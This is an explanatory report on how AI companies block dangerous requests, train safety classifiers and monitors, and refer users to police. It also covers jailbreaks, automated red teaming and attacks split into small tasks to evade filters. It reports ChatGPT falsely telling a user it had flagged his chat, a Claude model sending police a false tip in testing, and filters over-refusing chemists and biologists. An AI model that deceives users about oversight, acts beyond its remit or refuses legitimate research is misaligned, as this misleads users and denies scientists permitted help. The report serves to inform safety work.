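# Filtering dangerous requests and reporting misuse to law enforcement in deployed AI systems

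## What happens to a dangerous request in a deployed AI system

Companies that offer AI models to the public screen how people use them. A small share of users ask for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon, breaking into a computer network or defrauding strangers. Software checks messages and answers, and can stop an answer before the user sees it. Staff read some of the conversations the software flags, and can warn the user, close the account or, in a few cases, tell the police. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both describe such arrangements publicly and reported users to the authorities in 2026.

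### From message to referral

When a user asks a chatbot for help planning an attack on a public building, the first safeguard is the model's own training. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse to provide instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence, while still answering historical or preventive questions with the operational detail left out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan for an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user also had it edit status reports on other covert operations, so a model that refuses one request may still help the same person with others.

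Trained refusal can also fail outright. A *jailbreak* is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, so that it answers a question it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks work on only a single question, while a *universal jailbreak* works on most dangerous questions in a field. Universal jailbreaks matter more for something like a weapon, because someone building one needs answers to a long series of questions.

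Companies therefore use additional models alongside the first one. A *classifier*, or filter, scores a message or conversation for dangerous content, and the system blocks or flags whatever scores too high. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers at once during a conversation, each a Claude model set up to look for one type of violation. The system can also add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that guides the model's behaviour, to steer the model toward a safer answer. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the model from responding at all. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT users typically see a warning or a blocked reply at this stage. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 announcement that ChatGPT will be able to automatically end a chat that shows signs of fixation on violence, and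 that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

The software can also flag the conversation for later attention, even if the model answered every question. Blocking an answer doesn't mean that anyone will read the exchange. Some flags depend on more than one message. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and analyses the summaries together to find accounts whose use looks harmful only in aggregate.

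A person then reviews the flagged exchange. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read it in context and dismiss it, escalate it or find a violation. They may not be able to do this thoroughly at scale. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

If the reviewers find a violation, the company can act against the account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on sharing, and restricted or terminated access as possible actions. OpenAI chooses among them based on factors that include the severity of the violation and any past violations. A company that bans an account may also ban the same person's other accounts. The user can appeal.

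A *referral* is a report about a user that the company makes to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases more deeply and notifies the police when conversations meet its *referral threshold*, an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. This threshold has changed slightly. In a 2025 Futurism article, Al-Sibai quoted an earlier version that required an imminent threat of serious physical harm and under which the company "may" refer the case.

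OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that little can be concluded from this number because the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests or charges.

### Who makes the report

*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a woman in Florida who allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the local police. She now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she admitted to using Claude like a diary.

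Two other cases crossed borders. OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Anthropic gave the FBI the messages and data of a man in South Korea who had threatened its headquarters, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*. In all three cases, company staff made the report, not the model.

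Chatbots can mislead users about whether their conversations are flagged for review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full chats of a man who had spiralled into paranoia while using ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). ChatGPT had told the man that his conversation had triggered an internal flag and that it was also raising one manually. Neither had happened, and Futurism reported, based on Adler's analysis, that ChatGPT had no means of triggering a human review.

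Models that can act on the outside world can also contact police themselves. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Claude model sent police a false tip during testing. This was a malfunction, unrelated to the process by which Anthropic's staff refer users to police.

### Blocking, banning and reporting

Blocking an answer, closing an account and telling the authorities are separate decisions, though public argument often runs them together.

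Blocking a request affects only that exchange. Software usually does it within moments, the user keeps their account, and nobody outside the company hears about it. A user blocked by mistake loses an answer but can rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

Companies ban many users from their services. Anthropic (2026) counted 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. This total does not measure the number of dangerous users, because it also includes people who broke the terms of service or connected from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

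Once a company refers a user to law enforcement, the state controls the case and the company cannot withdraw it. Police accused a Brazilian farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

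Any of these acts can happen without the others. Most blocks lead to no ban. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported that OpenAI banned one account in June 2025 without telling the police, and that after the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not telling them. A user may also confide a threat to a chatbot as if to a diary, without asking for anything. There is then no answer worth blocking, and the only question is whether to tell someone.

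Referrals also differ from two larger flows of user data to the authorities. First, US law requires companies that find child sexual abuse material to report it to a clearing house, the CyberTipline. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. Second, the government requests data from companies. In the same six months, OpenAI received 146 requests for the content of users' conversations, 620 for other records and 28 emergency requests. In an *emergency disclosure*, a company hands over data without a court order because it believes that someone's life or safety is in danger. None of these figures includes cases in which OpenAI decided by itself to go to the police about a threat.

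### Kinds of misuse

Which of these responses matters most depends on the kind of misuse.

Useful instructions for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons are dangerous whoever receives them, and someone planning an attack has good reason to pose as a student. The main safeguard is therefore to block such requests. Before releasing a model, Anthropic works with government bodies and private firms to test how much the model adds to what a person could already do in these fields, then checks its safeguards against the threats those tests suggest.

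Requests for help with cyberattacks are harder to separate from honest work, because people who defend networks ask many of the same questions as attackers. A request for malware may stand out, and Anthropic's system can steer the model away from it. An attacker can also break a long intrusion into small coding tasks that may not stand out, and Anthropic built its method of summarising whole accounts partly to detect this kind of misuse.

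When a user threatens violence, reviewers have to judge whether the person means what they write, often from fragments. The model may have contributed nothing. OpenAI keeps its criteria flexible because someone planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. Nearly all the disputed referrals involve threats of violence.

Companies have the least discretion over child sexual abuse material. Software computes a hash, a short code derived from a file, for each uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. A match is strong evidence on its own, and the law requires the company to report it to the CyberTipline. Hashes cannot identify new images, so companies also use classifiers. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, announced a new detection tool and support for police investigators.

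Individual messages in fraud and influence operations look harmless. A romance scammer, for example, may need only a friendly letter in good English. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in how a group behaves over time. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that the company disrupted more than 40 networks this way between February 2024 and October 2025. OpenAI usually bans the accounts in bulk and publishes its findings. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) lists bans on accounts whose owners had posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. In August 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

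### False positives and missed cases

At every stage of this process, the system can wrongly flag a harmless message or user as dangerous (a *false positive*) or let a dangerous one pass (a missed case).

False positives and missed dangerous messages are linked because a classifier gives each message a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off score at which the system acts. A crime novelist, a toxicologist and a poisoner may use much the same words, so their scores overlap and no cut-off separates them cleanly. In a hypothetical example, 100 out of a million messages are dangerous. A low cut-off catches 90 of them but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless messages, about 10,000. Raising the cut-off reduces false positives to 0.1 per cent of harmless messages, about 1,000, but the filter then misses 40 dangerous messages instead of 10.

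A better classifier can reduce both errors at once, and so can a second check, such as human review, of whatever the classifier flags. Human review takes staff time, however, and a low cut-off in the classifier can overwhelm reviewers with harmless conversations.

Companies sometimes accept false positives deliberately. From late 2026, ChatGPT is to give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking, and to withhold practical information about weapons even from teenagers who show no sign of violent intent. OpenAI knows that most of these users are harmless but has decided that they lose little. The same reasoning would be much harder to defend for referrals to police, where an error can lead to a police visit or worse. Officers in South Korea found no dangerous materials when they followed up Anthropic's report, but this does not prove that the report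 was mistaken, since a threat can be serious even if the person who made it has no weapon.

Outsiders have little data for measuring either error. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and reversed about 1,700, or roughly 3 per cent. Outsiders can't infer the error rate for all bans from these figures, because most banned users never appealed and the company was judging its own decisions. Missed cases are even harder to measure, because there is no wrongly banned user to complain, and a missed case usually comes to light only if someone gets hurt.

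### The two disputes

The first dispute is about what to block. Some people favour strong filters that keep the most dangerous material from every user, even if some legitimate researchers are refused. Others argue that single messages reveal too little, and that companies should also monitor account activity over time.

People also disagree about whom to report to the police. The public reacted angrily as soon as OpenAI disclosed its reporting practice in 2025. Some argue that a company that learns of a credible threat should have a duty to report it. Others want referrals to stay rare, because most violent talk never leads to violence and people who fear a visit from the police may stop confiding in anyone.

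## The case for strong filters, and how they are built

People who build strong filters argue that a filter can prevent a great deal of harm even if some dangerous answers get past it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) made this case for Anthropic's first filters of this kind. They argue that someone without scientific training who uses a chatbot to make a chemical or biological weapon cannot check its answers, so the model has to be reliably right. The work takes many steps, and the model has to help with nearly all of them, in far more detail than a textbook gives. A filter that blocks most of the answers, or lets through only vague ones, leaves the person with instructions too patchy to follow.

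Suppose a project takes 50 consecutive steps and fails if any step fails. Suppose also that an amateur completes each step 95 per cent of the time with fully detailed answers from an unfiltered model, and 50 per cent of the time with answers half as detailed. Sharma and colleagues used their most successful tester as a guide to what an attacker could extract through the filter, and assumed full detail on 60 per cent of steps and half detail on the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77. That is a modest drop for one step, but over 50 steps the chance of finishing falls from 0.95⁵⁰, about 8 per cent, to 0.77⁵⁰, about two in a million. The reduction is roughly 36,000-fold, or about 100,000-fold according to Sharma and colleagues, who report the median of simulated cases instead of the average.

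Neither number is reliable. The calculation treats the steps as independent and gives the amateur one attempt at each, whereas a real person can come back and ask what went wrong. The 60 per cent figure overstates what a typical attacker would achieve, because it comes from the best of more than a hundred testers, who also received feedback on their attempts. Small losses at each step do multiply, but this matters only for long projects by people who depend on the model throughout. The argument does not cover a fraudster who wants a letter or an expert who needs help with a single hard step.

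Hardly any users ask how to make a nerve agent, so a strong filter confined to such subjects should also affect almost no one else. If a new threat appears, the company can retrain the filter without retraining the model it protects.

### Rules and training data

A classifier learns from labelled examples, but no company has a large stock of real conversations about making nerve agents, so Sharma and colleagues had a language model write the examples. They began with a *classifier constitution*, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For their chemical-weapons filter, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. It also covers ways to evade export controls and suppliers' checks.

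The permitted list includes ordinary chemistry, such as baking, soap-making and school laboratory work, and unrelated subjects, such as gardening. It also includes requests that are harmful but not chemical, such as creating a phishing scam or a fake ID. Anthropic does not want Claude to help with those either, but it relies on the model's own training and other safeguards to prevent that. Putting these harmful requests on the permitted list trains the classifier to detect one subject rather than bad intentions in general.

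A list of harmless subjects can help a classifier catch attacks as well as reduce false positives. Sharma and colleagues found that training on examples from such a list improved detection of attacks by more than 40 per cent. This was because they first fixed how many false positives they would accept, then chose the cut-off scores that caught the most attacks within that limit. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a very high cut-off to stay within the limit, so it misses many attacks. Training on harmless examples helps it distinguish the two, which allows a lower cut-off that catches more attacks.

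Constitutions have since grown much longer. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a downloadable classifier whose constitution runs to 46 files and 2,940 subcategories, covering subjects from weapons to defamation. Seventeen of the files list only harmless content. The rules vary with the severity of the subject. The constitution permits very little borderline content on CBRN weapons and child sexual abuse material, but leaves wide room for legitimate questions about drugs and fraud. For self-harm and hate speech, it warns of a high risk of false positives.

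From the constitution, Sharma and colleagues produced training data in several steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to assist but not to refuse, wrote questions across all the listed categories. It then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in, since a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier the wrong lesson.
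2. Software rewrote the examples in many forms (*augmentation*). It translated and paraphrased them, changed the surrounding system prompt and applied known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. The meaning stayed the same, so the label did too.
3. In *automated red teaming*, a model received descriptions of known jailbreaks and invented new ones. *Red teaming* means trying to defeat a safeguard in order to measure or improve it, and people usually do it.
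4. The team added a pool of harmless questions and answers from outside contractors, to show the classifier what ordinary use looks like.

More data did not always help. Sharma and colleagues left the automated attacks out of their later chemical-weapons filter because the supposedly harmless examples that process produced were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels less reliable. They also found that classifiers worked best when they started from a model with no safety training. A model that has learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful has to unlearn this before it can apply a narrower rule.

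### Stopping an answer partway through

The 2025 system used two classifiers. The *input classifier* read the user's message, and the *output classifier* read the model's answer. Chatbots show an answer piece by piece, and users would notice the delay if the system held back the whole answer for inspection. The output classifier therefore produced a new score at every token, which is a word or part of a word. If a score passed the cut-off, the system ended the answer there.

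This makes training harder, because each label applies to a whole answer while the classifier has to judge an unfinished one. Let *y* be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. After reading the first *t* tokens, the classifier produces a raw score zₜ. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts this to a probability pₜ that the complete answer will be harmful. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 4 becomes 0.98 and a score of −4 becomes 0.02. Training adjusts the classifier to make the following quantity, the *loss*, as small as possible:

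Loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities. It equals −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. If the answer is harmful, a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Σₜ sums the penalty over every position in the answer, so the total is lower if the classifier recognises a harmful answer early. The next-token loss measures how well the classifier still predicts the next token, the task language models are first trained on. Including this loss, with a weight λ, helps keep the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely.

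The simplest choice for pₜ is the current score, σ(zₜ). In use, however, the system cannot take back a decision to stop. If the score passes the cut-off at token 100, it makes no difference that token 101 would have looked harmless, because the user never sees it. The number that matters is the highest score so far, so Sharma and colleagues used this running maximum in training as well:

pₜ = max(σ(z₁), σ(z₂), …, σ(zₜ))

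Suppose a harmless answer has 500 tokens, and the classifier's probability of harm jumps to 0.9 at token 100 and immediately falls back. In use, this mistake would cut off the answer. If training used the current score, the mistake would add 2.3 to the loss at only one of the 500 positions, so it would have little effect. With the running maximum, it adds 2.3 at each of the 401 positions from token 100 onward. In a harmful answer, a dip in the score after the classifier has recognised the harm doesn't increase the loss, since the system would already have stopped the answer.

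The running maximum has a drawback. Only the highest-scoring token affects the result, so only that token provides a signal for improving the classifier, and training can become unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one choice to the other:

pₜ = (1 − ω) × σ(zₜ) + ω × max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ))

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

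A streaming filter could still stop an answer too late, after the user has seen the dangerous part. To check this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to automated attacks and cut each one where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or about 1 per cent, the text the user would already have seen was harmful.

### Reading the question and the answer together

Using separate classifiers for inputs and outputs left a gap, because neither classifier saw both the user's message and the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found answers that looked harmless to the output classifier and were recognisably dangerous only when read alongside the message that prompted them.

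Anthropic replaced the pair with a single *exchange classifier*. It scores the user's message, then scores the message and answer together as the answer is generated. The existing input classifier did this well without special training. In red teaming, the change roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses. It also increased the compute needed for filtering by 50 per cent, because a larger model now processed the answers.

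### Checking everything cheaply

Most conversations are so plainly harmless that checking them with a capable classifier wastes compute. In a *cascade*, a small classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to a larger one. The small classifier can be over-cautious without annoying users, because its false positives lead to a second check instead of a refusal. It mainly has to avoid missing dangerous exchanges, and a weak model can do this if its threshold is set low enough that it also flags many harmless ones.

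The first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Its first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage one and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. A newer, more efficient version of the second-stage classifier cut compute threefold by itself, so the rest of the redesign contributed a factor of about 1.8.

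By then, the first-stage classifier accounted for about 77 per cent of the compute used for filtering. If the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute to check an exchange, the first-stage classifier uses about 0.33 units. But the first stage checks every exchange, while the second checks only a tenth of them and so adds an average of 0.1 units per exchange. To save much more compute, Anthropic needed an initial check that used almost none.

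### The linear probe

A language model does a great deal of work on each token before it produces the next one. Each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, known as activations, which the system normally discards after use. A *linear probe* is a very cheap classifier that reads these activations. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

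Here ψₜ is the list of activations from all the layers at token *t*, joined together, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. The probe adds little computation because the guarded model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a fairly large open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

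Though simple, the probe let through fewer attacks than the low-compute classifier from the earlier cascade and nearly matched the high-compute one when tested on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming. Two changes to its training accounted for much of this performance.

One was to smooth the scores. A single token can produce a high score by accident, so Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the average of the last 16 scores:

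z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the average is −3.25, still well within the harmless range. A dangerous passage raises the scores of many tokens in a row, which raises the average. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. When the filter is running, it uses a moving average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number instead of the last 16.

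The other change was to how much each position counts in the loss. Suppose two conversations open with the same hundred words about how vaccines work, but one turns dangerous and the other stays harmless. The probe has to give the identical openings the same probability of being dangerous, *q*. If every position counts equally, the opening adds −log q to the loss in the dangerous conversation and −log(1 − q) in the harmless one. The total is smallest when q is 0.5, so training pushes the probe to score the opening as half-dangerous, although it contains nothing dangerous.

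The filter uses its score to decide whether to stop the text so far. An ordinary opening contains nothing to stop, even if a probability of 0.5 would be a sensible forecast of how the conversation might end. If such openings score 0.5, a low cut-off ends harmless conversations, while a high one leaves a narrower range of scores for distinguishing ordinary text from dangerous text. The 2025 loss had the same weakness because it penalised a low score at every position of a harmful answer, including a harmless beginning.

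Cunningham and colleagues solved the problem by giving more weight to positions with higher scores:

Loss = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The formula for wₜ is a *softmax*, which turns a list of scores into weights that add up to 1. The sum over *s* covers all the positions, and the setting τ controls how sharply the weights favour the highest scores. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

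Suppose the probe gives the vaccine opening a score of −4 and the dangerous passage a score of 4. Each token in the passage then has e⁸, or about 3,000, times the weight of a token in the opening. The penalty for treating the opening as harmless is therefore tiny, as long as the probe recognises the dangerous passage.

The same weights also make a single false alarm raise the loss sharply. If a harmless conversation has 999 positions with a score of −4 and one with a score of 4, the high-scoring position gets about three-quarters of the total weight, and the loss is about 3.0. With equal weights, the loss would be about 0.02. The larger penalty matches how the filter works in practice, since one false alarm is enough to cut off the rest of the answer.

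Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best. Using both also worked better than the running-maximum losses from 2025 when Cunningham and colleagues tried those on the probe.

### The final score

Anthropic's finished system uses the probe as the first stage of a cascade. If the probe's score stays low, the answer continues. If it passes a set level, a separate exchange classifier, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores:

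z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65. Anthropic's cut-off determines whether the system blocks an answer with that score. A strongly positive score from one component can therefore outweigh a mildly negative score from the other.

Keeping the probe's score in the final decision improved results because the probe and the separate classifier make different mistakes. The probe works from the guarded model's activations, and the classifier works from the text. When Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on attempted jailbreaks, the probe and the classifier agreed less often than two separate classifiers did. Combining two text classifiers brought only a small gain over the better one, while adding the probe brought a large gain. They chose the best weights for this comparison on the same data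 they used to measure success, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is, but weighting the scores equally did almost as well.

### What the filters cost

The *refusal rate* is the share of ordinary traffic that a filter blocks. Sharma and colleagues' first prototype blocked about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it useless as a product. They had tuned it to resist attacks, and most of the human red teaming in their paper tested this version.

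Their later chemical-weapons filter raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily be 50 per cent larger. The figure also covers only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method blocked about 1.74 per cent of traffic. The thousands of hours of human testing in the 2025 paper were therefore done on a different system from the one with the low refusal rate.

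Sharma and colleagues estimated that the chemical-weapons filter added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. They based this on 1,000 real exchanges, in which the input averaged about 19,300 tokens and the answer about 600. Input therefore made up about 97 per cent of the text that the two classifiers, which were the same size, had to process. For a company that serves millions of people, adding nearly a quarter to the computing bill is a strong reason to leave the filter out.

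The 2026 paper compares four systems, taking the cost of the older pair of classifiers as 100:

| System | Running cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier (3.5 against 150) and about 8 times less than the earlier cascade. Its refusal rate is slightly higher than either of theirs, so some of the saving may have made the system worse for users. But the comparison is loose because the refusal rates come from different periods.

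Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system in a *shadow deployment*, in which the filter scores real traffic without affecting it. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of queries to a second check, and the system would have refused 0.05 per cent, or about 500 in a million. More than 99 per cent of the queries that the probe flagged would have gone ahead.

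These refusal rates are easy to misread. Anthropic announced that the final system refuses 87 per cent less than the original classifiers, comparing its 0.05 per cent refusal rate with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper. Compared with the older system in the table, which refused 0.073 per cent, the reduction is about 32 per cent. The two older systems guarded different models and used different constitutions and cut-offs, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the new design. Anthropic also says the 0.05 per cent are refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts every refusal, including any that were justified.

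The saving in computing is much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the new system would add about 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. At that cost, the argument over the filter is mainly about whom it blocks.

### Filtering by topic

OpenAI has also used a cascade for biology. Cunningham and colleagues quote the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's published safety report on the model, which describes the first tier as "a fast, topical classifier model". This tier decides only whether the content is related to biology. If it is, a classifier that uses more compute checks whether it is dangerous. The first stage of Anthropic's cascade instead tries to detect the dangerous exchanges themselves.

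Biology is easier to recognise than danger, and outsiders can more easily understand where a topic filter draws the line. But every student's question about cell division triggers the second check, so the running cost depends on how many biology questions people ask. A topic filter also misses any dangerous exchange that it fails to recognise as biology. Anthropic's first stage can pass most biology without a second check, but it has to detect danger, which is harder, with a much simpler tool.

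In either design, the second check may add little. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, describes a cascade in which a fast classifier takes about 8 milliseconds per request and passes uncertain cases to a slower model. On a set of requests designed to confuse filters, the cascade caught 94.4 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 14.8 per cent of the harmless ones, while sending about a third of all requests to the slower model. The fast classifier did nearly as well with a lower cut-off and no second check, catching 95.5 per cent and wrongly flagging 16.2 per cent. The slower model alone caught about 97 per cent, with about as many false positives as the cascade. The test included only 210 harmless requests, and they were chosen because they look suspicious, so the false positive rate would be far lower on ordinary traffic.

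### The cost to legitimate science

Critics object that an average refusal rate doesn't show who gets refused. A filter for chemical weapons will rarely block someone who wants help with a cover letter, but it may often block a chemist.

Anthropic's own results support this. Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical-weapons filter on 1,000 ordinary conversations about chemistry from a public collection. The model itself refused 3.6 per cent of them, and the filter blocked another 3.4 per cent, about nine times the increase it caused in general traffic. The filter was more likely to mistake a question for a dangerous one when the question was more advanced. It wrongly blocked 1.5 per cent of chemistry questions from MMLU, a test at school and college level, and 26 per cent on GPQA, a graduate-level test.

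Sharma and colleagues reply that the classifier is not good enough at chemistry yet. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes while catching the same share of attacks, so the problem should shrink as models improve. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the low-compute probe of 2026 flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, although they give no figure. In the finished system, a flag from the probe leads only to a second check, which limits the effect of these false flags. The probe also supplies 55 per cent of the final score, however, so some of its bias against scientific language remains.

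A better classifier cannot settle every case, because the same work can serve both good and bad ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that came from research on the toxic components of snake venom. A filter that reads only the conversation cannot reliably tell a vaccine researcher from someone posing as one.

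This problem became much more pressing in June 2026, when Anthropic abandoned the narrow filter for its most capable public model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company was no longer sure that blocking a small set of questions about biological weapons was enough. Models had become better at real scientific work, and Anthropic was worried about well-resourced groups as well as amateurs. The original case for filters is weaker against such groups. Trained scientists can check the answers themselves and may need help with only one or two steps, so patchy access could be all they need.

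Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The system sent these queries to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of refusing them, and told the user. Because the user still gets an answer, a false positive does less harm, and a broad filter is easier to defend. In early data, fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved a fallback. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05 per cent of queries refused by the earlier system, because it counts whole sessions and also covers cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities.

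The filter angered some scientists. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, who mocked the restrictions on social media: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." His complaint does not measure how much research the filter held up, but Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

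In the company's defence, the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the filter. It also thought that the possible harm from a biological weapon justified a safety margin, in which the filter blocks some requests that are very probably harmless but close to dangerous ones. This defence is strongest if the broad filter is temporary, because the longer it stays in place, the more medical research it may delay, and people can die as a result of that delay too.

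Anthropic narrowed the filter within two months. Its staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The company reported about 85 per cent fewer biology fallbacks. People asking about symptoms, test results or school biology gained most, while the filter still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, says the 85 per cent reduction applied to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. It also confirms that requests involving life sciences research and development still go to the weaker Opus models, so the change did little for the professional researchers who had the most to lose.

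Anthropic offers its strongest model in two versions and vets users before giving them the less restricted one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models describes Fable 5.1 as the version for general use, with additional safeguards on biology and cybersecurity tasks that could serve good or bad ends. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted users. The current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, are divided the same way.

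OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, from its newest generation of models, handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also refuses fewer harmless ones. This result covers requests in general, and the chemistry results from 2025 showed that a model can improve on average while still refusing too many specialists.

Vetting could remove much of the conflict between safety and science, because a researcher at a known laboratory can show a legitimate purpose that would be impossible to establish from a single message. But it helps only the people the company admits. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only some US organisations had access, and Anthropic was working with the US government to extend it to others in the US and abroad. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company has since expanded the programme and that organisations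 doing biomedical research can apply. Scientists whose organisations have not been admitted still get the weaker model for research questions.

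## The case for watching accounts as well as messages

Knowing who a user is and what else they have asked can help a company decide whether to answer a request. People who favour monitoring accounts argue that a user's intent often becomes clear only across many messages. A filter that reads one exchange at a time will miss someone who spreads a harmful project over harmless-looking requests. It will also block innocent people whose requests resemble dangerous ones.

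Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from its investigators, describes a user in Kenya who had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50. The tweets were meant to look like the spontaneous views of ordinary citizens, and many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The user also promoted retail brands with the same template. A filter that read only one batch would have had little evidence to distinguish a covert political campaign from an advertising job.

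Requests for software can be just as hard to judge. Claude refused when two Iranian surveillance units openly asked for propaganda or profiles of people, but it helped with many of their programming tasks. One resulting tool was a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times utility and collected the identities of social media users.

People running an operation sometimes use the model only for clerical work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes propagandists in Russia who targeted Latin American countries and used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for a superior.

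A simplified calculation shows how much a series of messages can add. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is preparing a cyberattack, and that attackers are twice as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request, such as a question about scanning a network. Each such request then doubles the odds that the user is an attacker:

Odds after *n* requests = (1 / 9,999) × 2ⁿ

After one request, the chance that a user is an attacker is about 1 in 5,000, so a filter that blocked everyone at that point would block about 5,000 innocent people for each attacker. The chance rises to about 9 per cent after ten requests and about 62 per cent after 14.

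The formula overstates how much real messages reveal, because it treats each request as independent. A professional who defends networks may also send 14 such questions in a morning, and after the first few, the rest reveal little. A long history therefore separates attackers from casual users much better than from professionals. To tell attackers from professionals, an investigator needs other evidence, such as stolen data or a target that the user has no permission to test.

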